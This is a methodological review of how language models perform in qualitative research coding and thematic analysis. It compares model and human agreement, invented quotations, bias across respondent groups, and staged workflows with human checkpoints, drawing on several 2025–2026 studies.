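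The difficulty of checking is a useful addition to Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's items, because a checkpoint achieves little if the reviewer can't practically tell whether the output is right. The claim that coding single comments is low-risk is less convincing. One miscoded comment hardly matters among 10,000, but a model that misapplies a definition can miscode hundreds and affect the themes built on them. Hand-checking 900 comments is a sensible precaution against this. Zhou and colleagues don't compare their workflow's results with those of another arrangement, so the case shows that a team can work this way but doesn't establish that these levels of autonomy are the right ones.

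### Proposing or refuting, checked or unchecked

An earlier scheme asks about the model's role in the argument. Eschrich and Sterman (2024), in *A Framework For Discussing LLMs as Tools for Qualitative Analysis*, a short workshop paper, pose two questions. Is the model proposing an interpretation or refuting one? And does a researcher check its decisions directly? The answers give four kinds of use:

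| | The model proposes | The model refutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A person checks directly** | It suggests codes or groups them, and a researcher reviews the result | It looks for counter-examples to a theme, and a researcher reviews them |
| **No person checks directly** | It codes openly, without review | It applies a fixed codebook, without review |

Eschrich and Sterman's placement of the fixed codebook is odd. They see the model as eliminating the codes that don't fit each passage, but the remaining code is still a positive claim about what the passage means.

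They favour using models to find counter-examples for researchers to review. Positivists, in their terms, want an account that corresponds to reality, while constructivists doubt that anyone can establish this and explore several accounts that fit the evidence. The two groups disagree about the value of a model's proposals, but both want to discard accounts that the observations contradict. A researcher could develop a theme from a small sample by hand, then have a model search a much larger collection for cases that contradict it. The researcher would still make every interpretation, and could revise it before giving it up.

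In the home-care study, the model might test the theme that workers have stopped calling the tablets a burden by searching for workers who still complain about them. The researcher can easily judge the passages it finds but not the ones it passed over, and if it finds nothing, she may become too confident in the theme. To guard against this, she could plant a few known counter-examples or read a random sample of the transcripts where the model found nothing.

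The three scored autonomy items don't distinguish a model that looks for objections from one that writes the themes. With the same scaffolding, supervision and iteration, both would get the same score, although the first leaves much more of the interpretation to the researcher.

### A survey of 56 articles

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh used their questionnaire to see how social scientists divide the work with language models. In August 2025 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for social science articles published since 2023 that mentioned language models. The search returned 955 records, of which 950 had abstracts. DeepSeek-Reasoner v3.1 kept 234 in which a language model seemed to be a research tool and not only the object of study. GPT-5 screened those twice, and Sanaei and Rajabzadeh then checked the remaining articles by hand, which left 56.

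People saw only the articles the models had kept, so they could not restore one that DeepSeek had wrongly rejected. Rejecting an article was a consequential decision by Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's own definition, though they say they wanted a varied collection and not a complete one.

If an article used models in several ways, the coding rules generally selected the use with the highest autonomy. This could misrepresent an article like *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Nobody edited the ratings and choices collected from ten models acting as simulated participants, but the researchers reviewed the code and text that Claude helped them write. They explain this in a reporting checklist with items on whether a person reviewed, edited or approved each output, and who that person was. Such detail seems uncommon. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian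 Data?* (2026) notes that the literature widely endorses human oversight of model-assisted coding but rarely specifies what it involves in practice. Anyone scoring supervision from published articles will often have to guess or leave the item blank.

Across the 56 articles, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh report a correlation of −0.14 between depth and autonomy. They also scored reproducibility and rigor with an index that includes items such as shared prompts, comparison with human coders and discussion of limitations. This index had a correlation of −0.23 with depth and −0.03 with autonomy.

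These figures are very uncertain. If the 56 articles were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly:

| Pair | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Depth and autonomy | −0.14 | −0.39 to 0.13 |
| Depth and rigor | −0.23 | −0.46 to 0.04 |
| Autonomy and rigor | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |

All three intervals include zero. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, simulated how correlations change as a sample grows. For a true correlation of 0.1, they needed 252 cases to be 80% confident that the estimate would stay within about 0.1 of the truth, and 61 cases to stay within about 0.2. In one of their real datasets, the correlation fell from 0.69 with the first 20 people to 0.26 with 274.

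Even the direction of the autonomy correlations is unclear. If Sanaei and Rajabzadeh reverse-scored the items, the correlation of −0.14 means that models had slightly less autonomy in deeper tasks. If they didn't, it means that people had slightly less control over deeper tasks, which is the opposite of what Sanaei and Rajabzadeh recommend.

They present the correlations only as descriptions, and say that the survey's purpose was to show that the questionnaire works on published articles and that the articles differ. A sample of 56 is large enough for that. The sample also makes a very strong link between depth and autonomy unlikely, which supports treating them as separate dimensions. But both conclusions depend on the scores being accurate, and there are reasons to doubt that.

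### When five runs agree on the wrong answer

Language models also did the scoring. Besides the tweet-sorting error that all five of its runs shared, gpt-oss-120b made other mistakes, and Sanaei and Rajabzadeh called a random check of its results "disappointing". Many were mistakes a careless human assistant would make, such as mixing up two uses of a model in the same article. Others were errors of degree, which GPT-5 made too. Errors of degree matter a great deal for measuring autonomy because all three numbered items are scales of degree. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh mention three ways of coding the articles but describe only two, one with each model, and don't say which one produced the correlations.

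Running one model five times with the same prompt can show only that the model is consistent. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing agreement across different prompts and models. It warns that a coder who is right 95% of the time can still bias the results if the errors are related to the variables under study.

The tweet error could do this because it lowers depth scores mainly for articles that used fixed categories, which tend to score high on scaffolding and therefore low on autonomy. Low-autonomy studies would then look shallower than they were, which would weaken or hide any real tendency to keep tighter control over deeper tasks. With only 56 articles, two people could have coded the whole set by hand and measured how often the models were wrong.

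## How well models perform at different interpretive depths

Depth and autonomy scores describe a design before anyone runs it. They don't show how often the model will be wrong, and Pi and colleagues' suggestion that errors increase as claims get deeper is only a hypothesis.

The widest collection of evidence is a review of 42 health studies by Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*. They searched for studies up to December 2025 and concluded that models do well with explicit, descriptive content and worse with cultural, emotional or theoretical meaning. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is uneven. Most of the studies used versions of ChatGPT, often GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and much stronger models have appeared since. Some weren't really about analysing qualitative data. One, for example, tested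 whether chatbots give accurate information about HIV medication. The most striking figures in the abstract come from a single study, which found agreement of over 80% for descriptive themes and about 30% for culturally nuanced ones.

### Applying a fixed codebook

Models get their highest scores when researchers fix the categories in advance. For content analysis of this kind, Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues report kappas of about 0.7 to 0.96. In one study, GPT-3.5 looked for drug side effects in 10,000 Reddit posts and agreed with human annotators on more than 94% of them, and on more than 99% for serious side effects. If serious side effects were rare, raw agreement overstates how well the model found them.

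Even with a fixed codebook, accuracy seems to depend on how much interpretation a code requires. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, reached 84% accuracy on yes-or-no codes in a study of psychosocial autopsies, which are interviews about the life of someone who has died. It did well with concrete codes but often applied codes for behaviour and relationships where they didn't fit.

*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison. It used the transcript of a two-hour focus group in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool to support physical activity. A panel of three researchers wrote ten codes and agreed on which applied to each of 124 segments, making 1,240 yes-or-no decisions. Two other researchers then coded the transcript without seeing the panel's answers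 or the models' output. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts that runs on ChatGPT, also coded it. Hill and colleagues used the models in October 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger ones since.

Besides kappa, they calculated Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic that falls less than kappa when codes are rare. The codes here were very rare, since the panel applied them in only 7.8% of the decisions. It is therefore useful to add an imaginary coder who leaves every segment blank:

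| Coder | Agreement with panel | AC1 | Kappa | Share of panel's codes found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two human analysts, average | 92.7% | 0.92 | 0.34 | 34% |
| Three models, average | 93.5% | 0.93 | 0.34 | 30% |
| Imaginary coder who codes nothing | 92.2% | 0.92 | 0 | 0% |

Hill and colleagues decided in advance to call a model "non-inferior" if its AC1 was no more than 0.03 below the human average. All three models met this criterion, but so would a coder who applied no codes. ChatGPT-5 and Claude were statistically superior to the human analysts because they applied codes more sparingly and so produced fewer false positives, although they found slightly fewer of the panel's codes than the humans did on average.

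Kappa and the share of codes found are more informative here. On both measures, the models and the human analysts performed about equally, and neither came close to the panel. Both groups missed around two thirds of the roughly 97 instances where the panel applied a code.

The two panel members who did the coding agreed with each other far better, with a kappa of 0.93 before the third settled their differences. But one was reviewing the other's coding, and both had helped to write the codes, while the blinded analysts had only the written rules. The codebook probably left out much of what the panel meant by its codes, in which case a better model would have missed it too.

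### Finding themes in the data

Hill and colleagues also had the human analysts and the models develop codes from scratch. A qualitative researcher scored each result from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the panel's 14 codes. The human analysts averaged 3.64 and 4.07, while Claude averaged 3.64, QualiGPT 3.93 and ChatGPT-5 4.07. The models did about as well as the humans.

Only ChatGPT-5 passed the test for non-inferiority, which this time allowed a drop of half a point. With just 14 codes, the results for the other two models were too imprecise to rule out a larger drop. This is weak evidence that models do worse at inductive analysis, though Hill and colleagues read their results as supporting that view. The models did get the lowest scores on single codes, with Claude scoring 1 on the fragmentation of care and QualiGPT scoring 1 on the harm done by generic advice, while neither human scored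 below 2 on any code.

The differences in framing are more interesting than the scores. When participants complained that nobody treated them as individuals, the human analysts wrote codes such as "patients as individuals", while the models tended to describe a fault in the health system's design. When one participant asked whether the tool could adjust to conditions that fluctuate, the models readily turned this into a requirement for flexible programs, and only one of the two humans gave it a separate code. Neither framing is wrong, but a study of what illness is like would lose some of the patients' experience if it used the models' version. The models also mentioned AI more often than the humans did, sometimes for passages that had little to do with it.

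Models also performed well at this level in other studies. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues describe one in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 83% concordance with a human analysis of interviews at a community eye clinic. In another, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard reproduced 71% of human themes when working inductively but only 50–58% when working deductively, the opposite of what a simple ranking by depth would predict. The blog article *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a 2025 focus group study by Wong and colleagues in which model-assisted workflows reproduced over 90% of the researchers' sub-themes. However, the workflows produced broader, vaguer themes and sometimes missed a rare one.

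A high percentage of matching themes can hide this kind of loss, as Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*. They used hour-long interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for fistula, an injury that can leave women unable to control their urine. Interviewers spoke to the women in local languages, and the team translated the transcripts into English. Six researchers from Uganda and the United States developed the codebook. One of them then had GPT-4o analyse the same transcripts through Versa, a private system at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and is now several generations old.

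The model produced 39 codes and the researchers 54, with 35 in common, so the model missed about a third of the researchers' codes and added few of its own. The themes differed more. For the women's experience of living with fistula, the model working inductively produced "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which are general enough to have been written without the interviews. The researchers' themes included "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred".

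When the model received the human codebook, it added "coping mechanisms", but its output was otherwise about as general as before. It also dropped words that the women had used for their daily work, such as "digging" and "jerrycan". Pechilis and colleagues attribute this to training on mostly Western text. That may be right, but summaries tend to replace particular words with general ones in any culture. The model also kept the point about physical activity.

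### How much time the model saved

Pechilis and colleagues report that the human analysis took about 15 hours, nine on the codebook and six on writing, while the model's took about 2.5, which makes the model six times faster. This comparison excludes another 59 hours that the researchers spent applying the codes to the transcripts, because the model did no equivalent work.

Excluding those hours is fair in a like-for-like comparison, but a team planning a study should count them. If the model had replaced the 15 hours and the researchers had still coded the transcripts by hand, the total would have fallen from about 74 hours to 61.5, a saving of 17%. Checking the model's work would reduce the saving. Models can apply codes to passages, as they did for Hill and colleagues, so the larger saving may be possible, but this study didn't measure it.

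Some of the studies that Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues reviewed report much larger time savings, up to 97%. They note that preparing the data and checking the output use up some of that time. Hill and colleagues timed neither the analysis nor the checking.

### Invented and altered quotations

Whether a participant said certain words has a right answer, so quotations are among the easiest parts of an analysis to check. Hill and colleagues checked all 168 segments that the models cited as evidence for their inductive codes:

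| | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Segments cited | 34 | 55 | 79 |
| No match with the transcript or the code | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Facilitator's words coded as data | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Partial match | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total error rate** | **8.8%** | **18.2%** | **10.1%** |

Hill and colleagues report three error rates, each averaged across the models. The strict rate, 1.2%, counts only evidence that didn't match. The expanded rate, 8.6%, adds the facilitators' words, which the instructions had excluded, and the comprehensive rate, 12.4%, also adds partial matches. Fourteen of the 21 errors were facilitators' words. The transcript labelled the speakers, so a simple filter could have caught these errors. They didn't run the same check on the human analysts, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

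GPT-4o did much worse with the Ugandan interviews. In the inductive analysis, four of the eight excerpts about living with fistula were in quotation marks but were not things the women had said. One began, "Emotionally, the respondent faced significant distress". In the second analysis, which used the human codebook, two of 11 excerpts were paraphrases and one had the wrong participant's number.

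The workflow may have caused some of these errors. GPT-4o analysed each interview separately, and the researcher then asked it to condense its 17 write-ups into one. The sentence about "the respondent" reads like a line from one of those write-ups, and the model could have mistaken it for interview text when condensing them. Going back to the transcripts for every quotation might have avoided this.

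Accurate quotations can mislead too. One woman recalled people telling her that surgeons can't operate on a bladder because it is like a plastic bag, and that she was meant to die. The model quoted this but left out the next sentence, in which she said she had asked herself why she didn't kill herself. A search for the quoted words would find them in the transcript but would not show that anything was missing, so somebody has to read what comes before and after.

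Four of the five studies of quotation in Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues' review also found invented, paraphrased or misattributed quotations. The low strict rate in Hill and colleagues' study suggests that newer models invent quotations much less often, but that rate comes from one short transcript and a prompt that required a word-for-word quotation and a segment number for every code.

### Latent meaning and theory

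Sakaguchi and colleagues had GPT-4 analyse interviews in Japanese and found that agreement fell from 80% to 30% for culturally nuanced themes. This is the clearest drop with interpretive depth in the review. However, the study used one dataset and a model from 2023, and newer models handle Japanese far better.

Hill and colleagues also concluded that their models struggled with latent meaning. For example, they said the models recognised peer support where participants mentioned it explicitly, while the human analysts inferred more. The scores don't clearly support this. On the code for peer support, the humans scored 3 and 5 and the models 4, 4 and 3. On a related code about communities, the models scored slightly higher on average than the humans. The written comparison may reflect a difference in depth that a five-point scale misses. But Hill and colleagues describe blinding only the analysts,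 not the person who compared the analyses, and someone who knows which analysis came from a model may read it as shallower.

In *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, Vikan, Aryan and colleagues (2025) tested a model on the kind of analysis that depends most on the researcher's own judgment. They used one interview with a Norwegian operating room nurse, from their earlier study of patient safety, to lead the model through the phases of reflexive thematic analysis in seven rounds of tests between November 2024 and January 2025.

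The model's codes were mostly keywords such as "surgeon". When the researchers asked it to turn keywords into ideas, "teamwork" became "team collaboration". It misinterpreted an ironic remark and missed the nurse's comments about trust and the well-being of staff. When they asked for direct quotations, it invented some and gave page and line numbers for them. It was also poor at connecting the interview to theories. After they introduced a theory of patient safety culture, it made up a false definition and changed its earlier themes to fit. They concluded that the model saved no time and might have added work.

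These are poor results, but the model was Mistral-7B, which is small enough to run on a desktop computer. Vikan and colleagues chose it to keep the interview off the internet and to test a basic model without reasoning abilities. It was far weaker than the best models of the time, let alone those of late 2026. They also removed the interviewer's questions and the marks for pauses before the tests, which probably made irony harder for the model to recognise. The study is a good reason for caution about small local models, but it can't show whether a strong model could support reflexive analysis. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues mention a study in which a larger local model, Llama 2 70B, followed the same phases and produced results moderately to substantially similar to human coding.

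The small model contributed a few useful ideas. "Speaking up" and "empowerment" resembled themes from the original study, and Vikan and colleagues thought such suggestions could help researchers notice gaps in their own perspective. But the useful suggestions appeared at random among the errors, and only someone who knew the interview well could distinguish them from the errors.

Models have done better with theory when they had more material to work from. In one study in the review, GPT-4 Turbo and human researchers applied grounded theory to the same material and produced largely similar theoretical frameworks, though the model's had weaker connections between categories. The model took about a day and the humans took three weeks. Another study tested whether GPT-4 could reproduce a diagram of causes and feedback loops that researchers had drawn in 2019 for an obesity prevention programme.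 It found more feedback loops than the researchers had, but sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. Such mistakes can make an analysis seem richer, because each false link can create another loop.

### Using a model to judge interpretations

If models could rate interpretations reliably, researchers could test many more interpretations. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, using 712 excerpts from eight interviews with mathematics teachers. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one sentence per excerpt on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rated the sentences. Human raters scored 60 of them, with three people rating each one.

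The human raters gave every model its lowest marks for preserving nuance, with averages between 3.0 and 3.5 out of 5. Marks for coherence were between 4.1 and 4.9. Because the sentences read well, it's easy to overlook the nuance they lose. But Han and colleagues didn't include any sentences written by people, so we can't tell whether a human analyst would have scored higher on nuance.

The model judge and the human raters ranked the five models in a roughly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.60. With only five models, the correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The judge and the raters agreed on which two models were worst. Han and colleagues suggest using a model judge to eliminate weak candidates before people compare the rest. One of the two worst models was Gemini, whose sentences often broke off halfway. The cut-offs may reflect the settings more than Gemini's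 ability to interpret, and a researcher could have spotted them without a judge.

The largest disagreements between the human raters and the judge over single excerpts are more informative. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because nobody had explicitly mentioned astonishment. When someone else said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model claimed that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this claim a 5, but the human raters gave it 2.22.

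A researcher who used this judge to select a model would therefore tend to favour models that stay close to the wording, which is the wrong preference for a study of latent meaning. But the judge used Amazon's standard definition of faithfulness, which requires an answer to stay grounded in the context and avoid unsupported information. A definition that allowed reasonable inferences might have produced better ratings, though Han and colleagues didn't test one.

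### Errors that differ between groups of respondents

The comparisons so far have been about how many errors a model makes, but who the errors affect can matter more. Suppose the home-care researcher has a model code 200 workers as resigned or not, half of them native English speakers and half not. In each group, 40 workers are actually resigned. Among the native speakers, the model misses two resigned workers and wrongly codes two others as resigned. Among the non-native speakers, it misses 16 because they express resignation in ways it doesn't recognise, and it wrongly codes no one as resigned.

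| | Native speakers | Other workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actually resigned | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Coded as resigned | 40 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 84% |

Overall accuracy is 90%, which most teams would be happy with, but the researcher would report that native speakers are much more likely to be resigned when there is no difference between the groups. She might even develop a theory to explain the supposed difference. If the model had made the same 20 errors evenly, with five misses and five false additions in each group, both groups would have been at 40%. Collecting more interviews wouldn't help, because the model would keep missing the same kind of remark.

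In 2023, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao found that language models coding interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh made errors that varied systematically with the characteristics of the people interviewed. The study has since appeared in *Sociological Methods and Research*, according to *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The models they used are long out of date. Newer ones may make fewer such errors, but those that remain could still fall mostly on one group.

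Few researchers seem to check for this. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues list the evaluation of algorithmic bias as a gap in the health studies they reviewed. A simple check is to code a sample from each group by hand and compare the model's errors between groups. The sample has to be fairly large, because with ten workers from each group in the example, the researcher would expect about two errors in one group and none or one in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

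### Why agreement falls with depth

The drop in performance at greater interpretive depth could reflect which models were tested. The clearest failures with latent meaning and theory involved GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, while ChatGPT-5 matched the better of two human analysts at finding themes. But the studies also differ in data, language and method. None tested several generations of models on the same material at every depth, so we can't tell how much of the gap newer models have closed.

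Performance depends partly on the instructions. Simply Psychology's *Can AI Decode How We Soothe Others?* describes a study in which ChatGPT classified how people comfort each other in thousands of short stories. At first it mistook casual talk for deep empathy. After the researchers wrote clearer definitions, drew sharper contrasts between the categories and gave it smaller batches, agreement with human coders rose above 90% in some cases. Recognising empathy takes some inference, so careful instructions can help with more than surface codes. But they can also make a code shallower if researchers raise agreement by reducing empathy to a list of phrases.

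A third possibility is that people agree less about deeper meanings, in which case even a perfect model would agree less with any one person. People disagreed substantially in both studies that measured human agreement. Hill and colleagues' blinded analysts had an average kappa of 0.34 with the panel. In Han and colleagues' study, single raters had a reliability of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, and averaging three raters raised it to about 0.75.

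Hill and colleagues' results for separate codes also fit this explanation. The models mostly did well and badly on the same codes as the human analysts. For privacy concerns, the average kappas were 0.64 for the humans and 0.45 for the models. For patient involvement in designing the tool, they were 0.15 and 0.02. The main exception was a code for how people and AI interact in health care, where the models reached 0.50 and the humans only 0.11. Hill and colleagues point out that models may do unusually well on topics, like this one, that people have written a lot about.

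Because people also disagree with each other, a low agreement score between a researcher and a model is hard to interpret by itself. In the home-care study, a kappa of 0.4 between the researcher and a model on "resignation" could mean that the model interprets people badly, or that two experienced researchers would also reach only 0.4. The researcher can find out which by having a colleague code the same sample independently before either of them looks at the model's answers. Disagreement between people doesn't excuse an invented quotation or a missed statement about suicide, and these errors are good reasons to check a model's work at any depth.

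## Splitting an analysis into stages with human approval

When the model works in stages, the researcher can check and correct the passages it picked, the codes it attached and how it grouped them, each before the next stage uses it. A finished list of themes alone gives her little to check except the quotations. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh distinguish two ways of splitting the work. In vertical decomposition, the model extracts evidence, then groups codes, then drafts themes, with each stage building on the one before. In horizontal decomposition, parallel runs analyze either different segments of the material or the same material with a different question each.

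The home-care study could use both. The model first copies out everything each worker says about the tablets, one transcript at a time. It then suggests codes, which the researcher turns into a codebook. Three parallel runs follow, one on where workers write their notes, one on complaints and one on remarks about managers. Finally, the researcher reads the passages from workers who write notes in their own time and never complain, and develops from them the theme that these workers have stopped calling the tablets a burden.

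That theme is a latent reading, but the model did not have to make it in any one run. The interpretation deepens over several steps, and the researcher takes the most important ones, so a deep analysis can leave the model with little autonomy. With a single prompt, the model would have chosen the evidence, the categories and the reading all at once, and left no record of its choices.

Splitting an analysis into stages reduces the model's autonomy only if the analysis stops at checkpoints until a person has reviewed, changed or approved the work so far. If nobody intervenes between the stages, the model still makes every consequential decision, only in several calls instead of one.

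### A six-step plan for radio transcripts

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh sketch a plan for coding archival radio transcripts without fixed categories. They offer it as an example and don't report running it.

| Step | Who does it | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggest descriptive codes for short segments | Model | Beforehand: what kind of code to look for, which worked examples to give, and that the model may decline to code |
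| 2. Combine the suggestions into a provisional codebook | **Researcher** | Which codes exist and what each one means |
| 3. Apply the codebook in parallel runs, flagging conflicts and segments that don't fit | Model | Nothing during the runs |
| 4. Challenge the codebook by proposing merges, splits and counter-examples, with citations | Model | Nothing during the pass |
| 5. Revise the codebook | **Researcher** | Which proposals to accept and how to settle the conflicts |
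| 6. Code the whole collection and reconcile disagreements | Model, then probably a researcher | Which code stands where the runs disagree |

The steps are in a sensible order. By step 5, the researcher has seen how her codebook works on real segments and has a list of objections to it, which is much better than approving definitions that nobody has tried. Step 6 leaves unclear who reconciles the disagreements, and a majority vote among model runs would settle disputed codes without her. The plan also ends with a coded collection, so the researcher still has to work out what the codes mean together.

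### One letter, analysed in three ways

To test whether more stages help, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh had GPT-5 look for constitutional elements in Ali ibn Abi Talib's letter to his governor for Egypt. They compared three designs:

- **One call.** The model received the Arabic text and a request to extract constitutional elements. It returned 20, each with quotations, a rationale and a confidence score.
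- **Two stages.** The model first drew a list of elements from an encyclopedia entry on constitutionalism, and the researchers gave feedback until they found the list acceptable. A second call then looked for all 17 elements in the letter and scored the strength of each from 0 to 10.
- **Many stages.** The researchers used the same approved list but ran a separate call for each element. A final call combined the results into a report.

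All three designs led to the same broad conclusion, that the letter places the governor under a higher law and limits him with procedures such as public hearings and independent judges. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh acknowledge that a single call would have been enough for a one-sentence answer. The two staged versions gave very similar scores. They matched on seven elements, differed by one point on eight, and by two points on the other two.

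This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because both versions scored 15 of the 17 elements at 6 or more. A careless run that gave all 15 an 8 would also have been within two points of both versions on those elements.

The separate calls added some detail. On limits to the governor's jurisdiction, the two-stage version cited passages about shared resources, hoarding and offers of peace, and gave a score of 6. The many-stage version also cited the list of duties in his appointment and the instruction to leave people's hidden faults to God, and gave an 8. Narrow questions don't always raise scores, since the score for rules on amending the constitution fell from 2 to 0.

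Sanaei and Rajabzadeh conclude that the version with the most stages was the most reliable, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They set out to compare the versions on agreement with human judgment, stability over repeated runs and completeness of the audit trail, but they report no figures for any of these. They tested one model on one text, a letter the model had seen in training. They also repeated steps until they were satisfied with the output, which keeps people in control but makes it easy to stop once the output looks as expected.

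The single call also lacked the approved list of elements. The two-stage version is in effect a single call with that list added, and splitting the analysis further barely changed the scores, so much of the benefit may have come from the list. The list clearly helped to record what the letter lacks. A model asked to extract elements returns the ones it finds, so the single call never mentioned that the letter has no rule for amending its basic norms. With the list, the model had to look for such a rule and report that it was missing, which is useful to a historian.

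### Deciding which parts people must do

Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, describe a method for deciding where people are necessary, which they used in a working study with a deadline. More than 35 researchers were studying diabetes care at 12 US community health centres, and had 167 interviews with about 1.3 million words. Their method has four steps:

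1. **Define the task.** Researchers do it by hand on a small sample. They also decide which parts people must do in order to know the data well enough to judge the model's output later.
2. **Design the method.** They split the task into parts and write down the purpose of each, along with anything researchers contribute without noticing, such as background knowledge. They then try out different divisions of labour.
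3. **Test it at small scale.** Two researchers compare results produced with and without the model.
4. **Apply it to everything**, and keep track of how people actually use the output.

To pass the third step, the assisted and manual versions should differ no more than two researchers' versions would. This standard is reasonable because interpretive work has no single right answer. But Ronaghi and colleagues relied on their own sense of how much researchers differ instead of measuring it, and they don't describe hiding from the evaluators which version was which.

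**Synthesis.** The first task was to give each centre a report comparing it with the others in 22 areas of care. Researchers summarised each centre themselves to get to know the data. GPT-4o then sorted the points from all the centres into themes without rewording them, and put anything left over in a "miscellaneous" group so that nothing was lost. That group often showed where a team had misunderstood what an area of care was meant to cover.

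The researchers kept most of the model's themes but made them more specific. They also had OpenAI's o1 write the comparisons, but decided these were not good enough to send out. On telehealth, for example, o1 attributed differences in use to the preferences of staff and patients. The researcher's version described how one centre had medical assistants run a clinic for tests that patients need in person, which another centre could copy. The model also included every point it received, while the researchers left out what practitioners would already know. In the final method, the model grouped the points and people wrote the comparisons.

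In the small-scale test, two researchers each wrote one comparison by hand and another while consulting the model's output. Using the output reduced the time by 30% for one and 55% for the other, and the team judged the quality to be comparable. The researcher who saved less time already knew the data better. These figures are rough because the test covered only two people and two areas of care, and they exclude the time spent writing the original summaries by hand.

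The second task was deductive coding, which meant applying 19 codes to all the interviews. Giving GPT-4o a whole interview and a code definition produced vague answers that missed relevant material, and half of the centres had more text than the model could process at once. The team therefore used a search system to retrieve passages related to each code and gave the model only those.

Earlier, when the researchers tried the task by hand, one of them coded passages about health education as "team-based care" because she knew how the teams worked, although the definition didn't mention health education. A search for similar wording would probably miss such links, so the researchers wrote 177 narrower questions to cover them. They asked versions with and without examples because the model stuck too closely to any examples it was given. Its answers were also too positive, so they added questions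 about barriers.

They tested this on six interviews and four codes. The model's analysis and the researcher's shared many points, but the researcher's covered more about relationships between people and the model's more about structures and processes. The model also generalized one person's remark to a whole centre, and when a centre had nothing relevant to a code, it produced loosely related material instead of reporting that there was nothing. The researchers ended up using its summaries mainly to find quotations, which they then interpreted by going back to the transcripts.

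Ronaghi and colleagues estimate that manual coding would have taken one person 93 working weeks. They extrapolated from one researcher, who spent 15 hours applying four codes to three transcripts, or 1.25 hours per code per transcript. The estimate assumes that applying 19 codes takes almost five times as long as applying four. If she could apply all 19 in the five hours she spent on each transcript, the 167 interviews would take 835 hours, or about 21 weeks. The real figure is probably between these two estimates.

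They give no total time for the assisted version, which would have to include writing the questions, building the software and rereading transcripts. The output had about 30 points per code for each centre, or roughly 6,800 in all. The model very likely saved a lot of time, but nobody measured how much.

### Stages without approval

Bai and Finkelstein (2026) ran a larger test of whether the stages themselves improve the results, reported in *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*. In their pipeline, one module extracts codes from transcripts, a second merges similar codes and a third generates themes. Each module runs in a fresh conversation. They tried the pipeline with three models on interviews from three studies of home rehabilitation, with 15 to 17 patients each, and compared five ways of getting from transcripts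 to themes.

They measured how close the model's themes came to those of the original researchers with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and equals 1 when these point in the same direction. In their examples, well-matched themes scored 0.89 to 0.96 and themes about different topics still scored 0.75 to 0.80, so small differences matter more than they would on a scale that started at zero. These are the averages over the three studies:

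| Route to the themes | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code each transcript, no merging | 0.858 | 0.868 | 0.883 |
| Code each transcript, merge in batches | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.880 |
| The same, then merge again | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.889 |
| Code each transcript, merge everything at once | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| Code all transcripts in one call | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.888 |

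The simplest route, in the last row, did about as well as the longest one with Opus and slightly better with the other two models. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of route. Bai and Finkelstein ran each combination only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that adding stages brings the themes closer to those of human researchers.

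The similarity score may miss a benefit of coding transcripts separately, however. Gemini returned about ten codes per call, regardless of how much text it received. When it coded all 17 interviews about lung disease in one call, it produced 10 codes and 3 themes, and scored 0.866. When it coded them one at a time, it produced 185 codes and 11 themes, and scored 0.840. The human analysis had 169 codes and 7 themes. Three broad themes can resemble the human ones while leaving out most of what the patients said, including rare but medically important problems. If a model's output has a fairly fixed length, coding the transcripts separately may be the only way to get this detail.

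Merging codes can then remove distinctions. GPT-5.2's 314 codes for the same interviews fell to 114 after one round of merging and to 64 after two. Some of the merged codes were duplicates, but a distinction lost in the first round can't be recovered in the second. Bai and Finkelstein think this may be why GPT-5.2 did worse after repeated merging.

The paper describes no step where a researcher approves the codes before the next module uses them, although it calls the pipeline a collaboration between people and AI. One author collected the codes, and a script numbered them. The model therefore had a great deal of autonomy despite the stages. Every merged code kept a valid link to the codes it came from, so it would be easy to add a checkpoint where a researcher reviews the merges.

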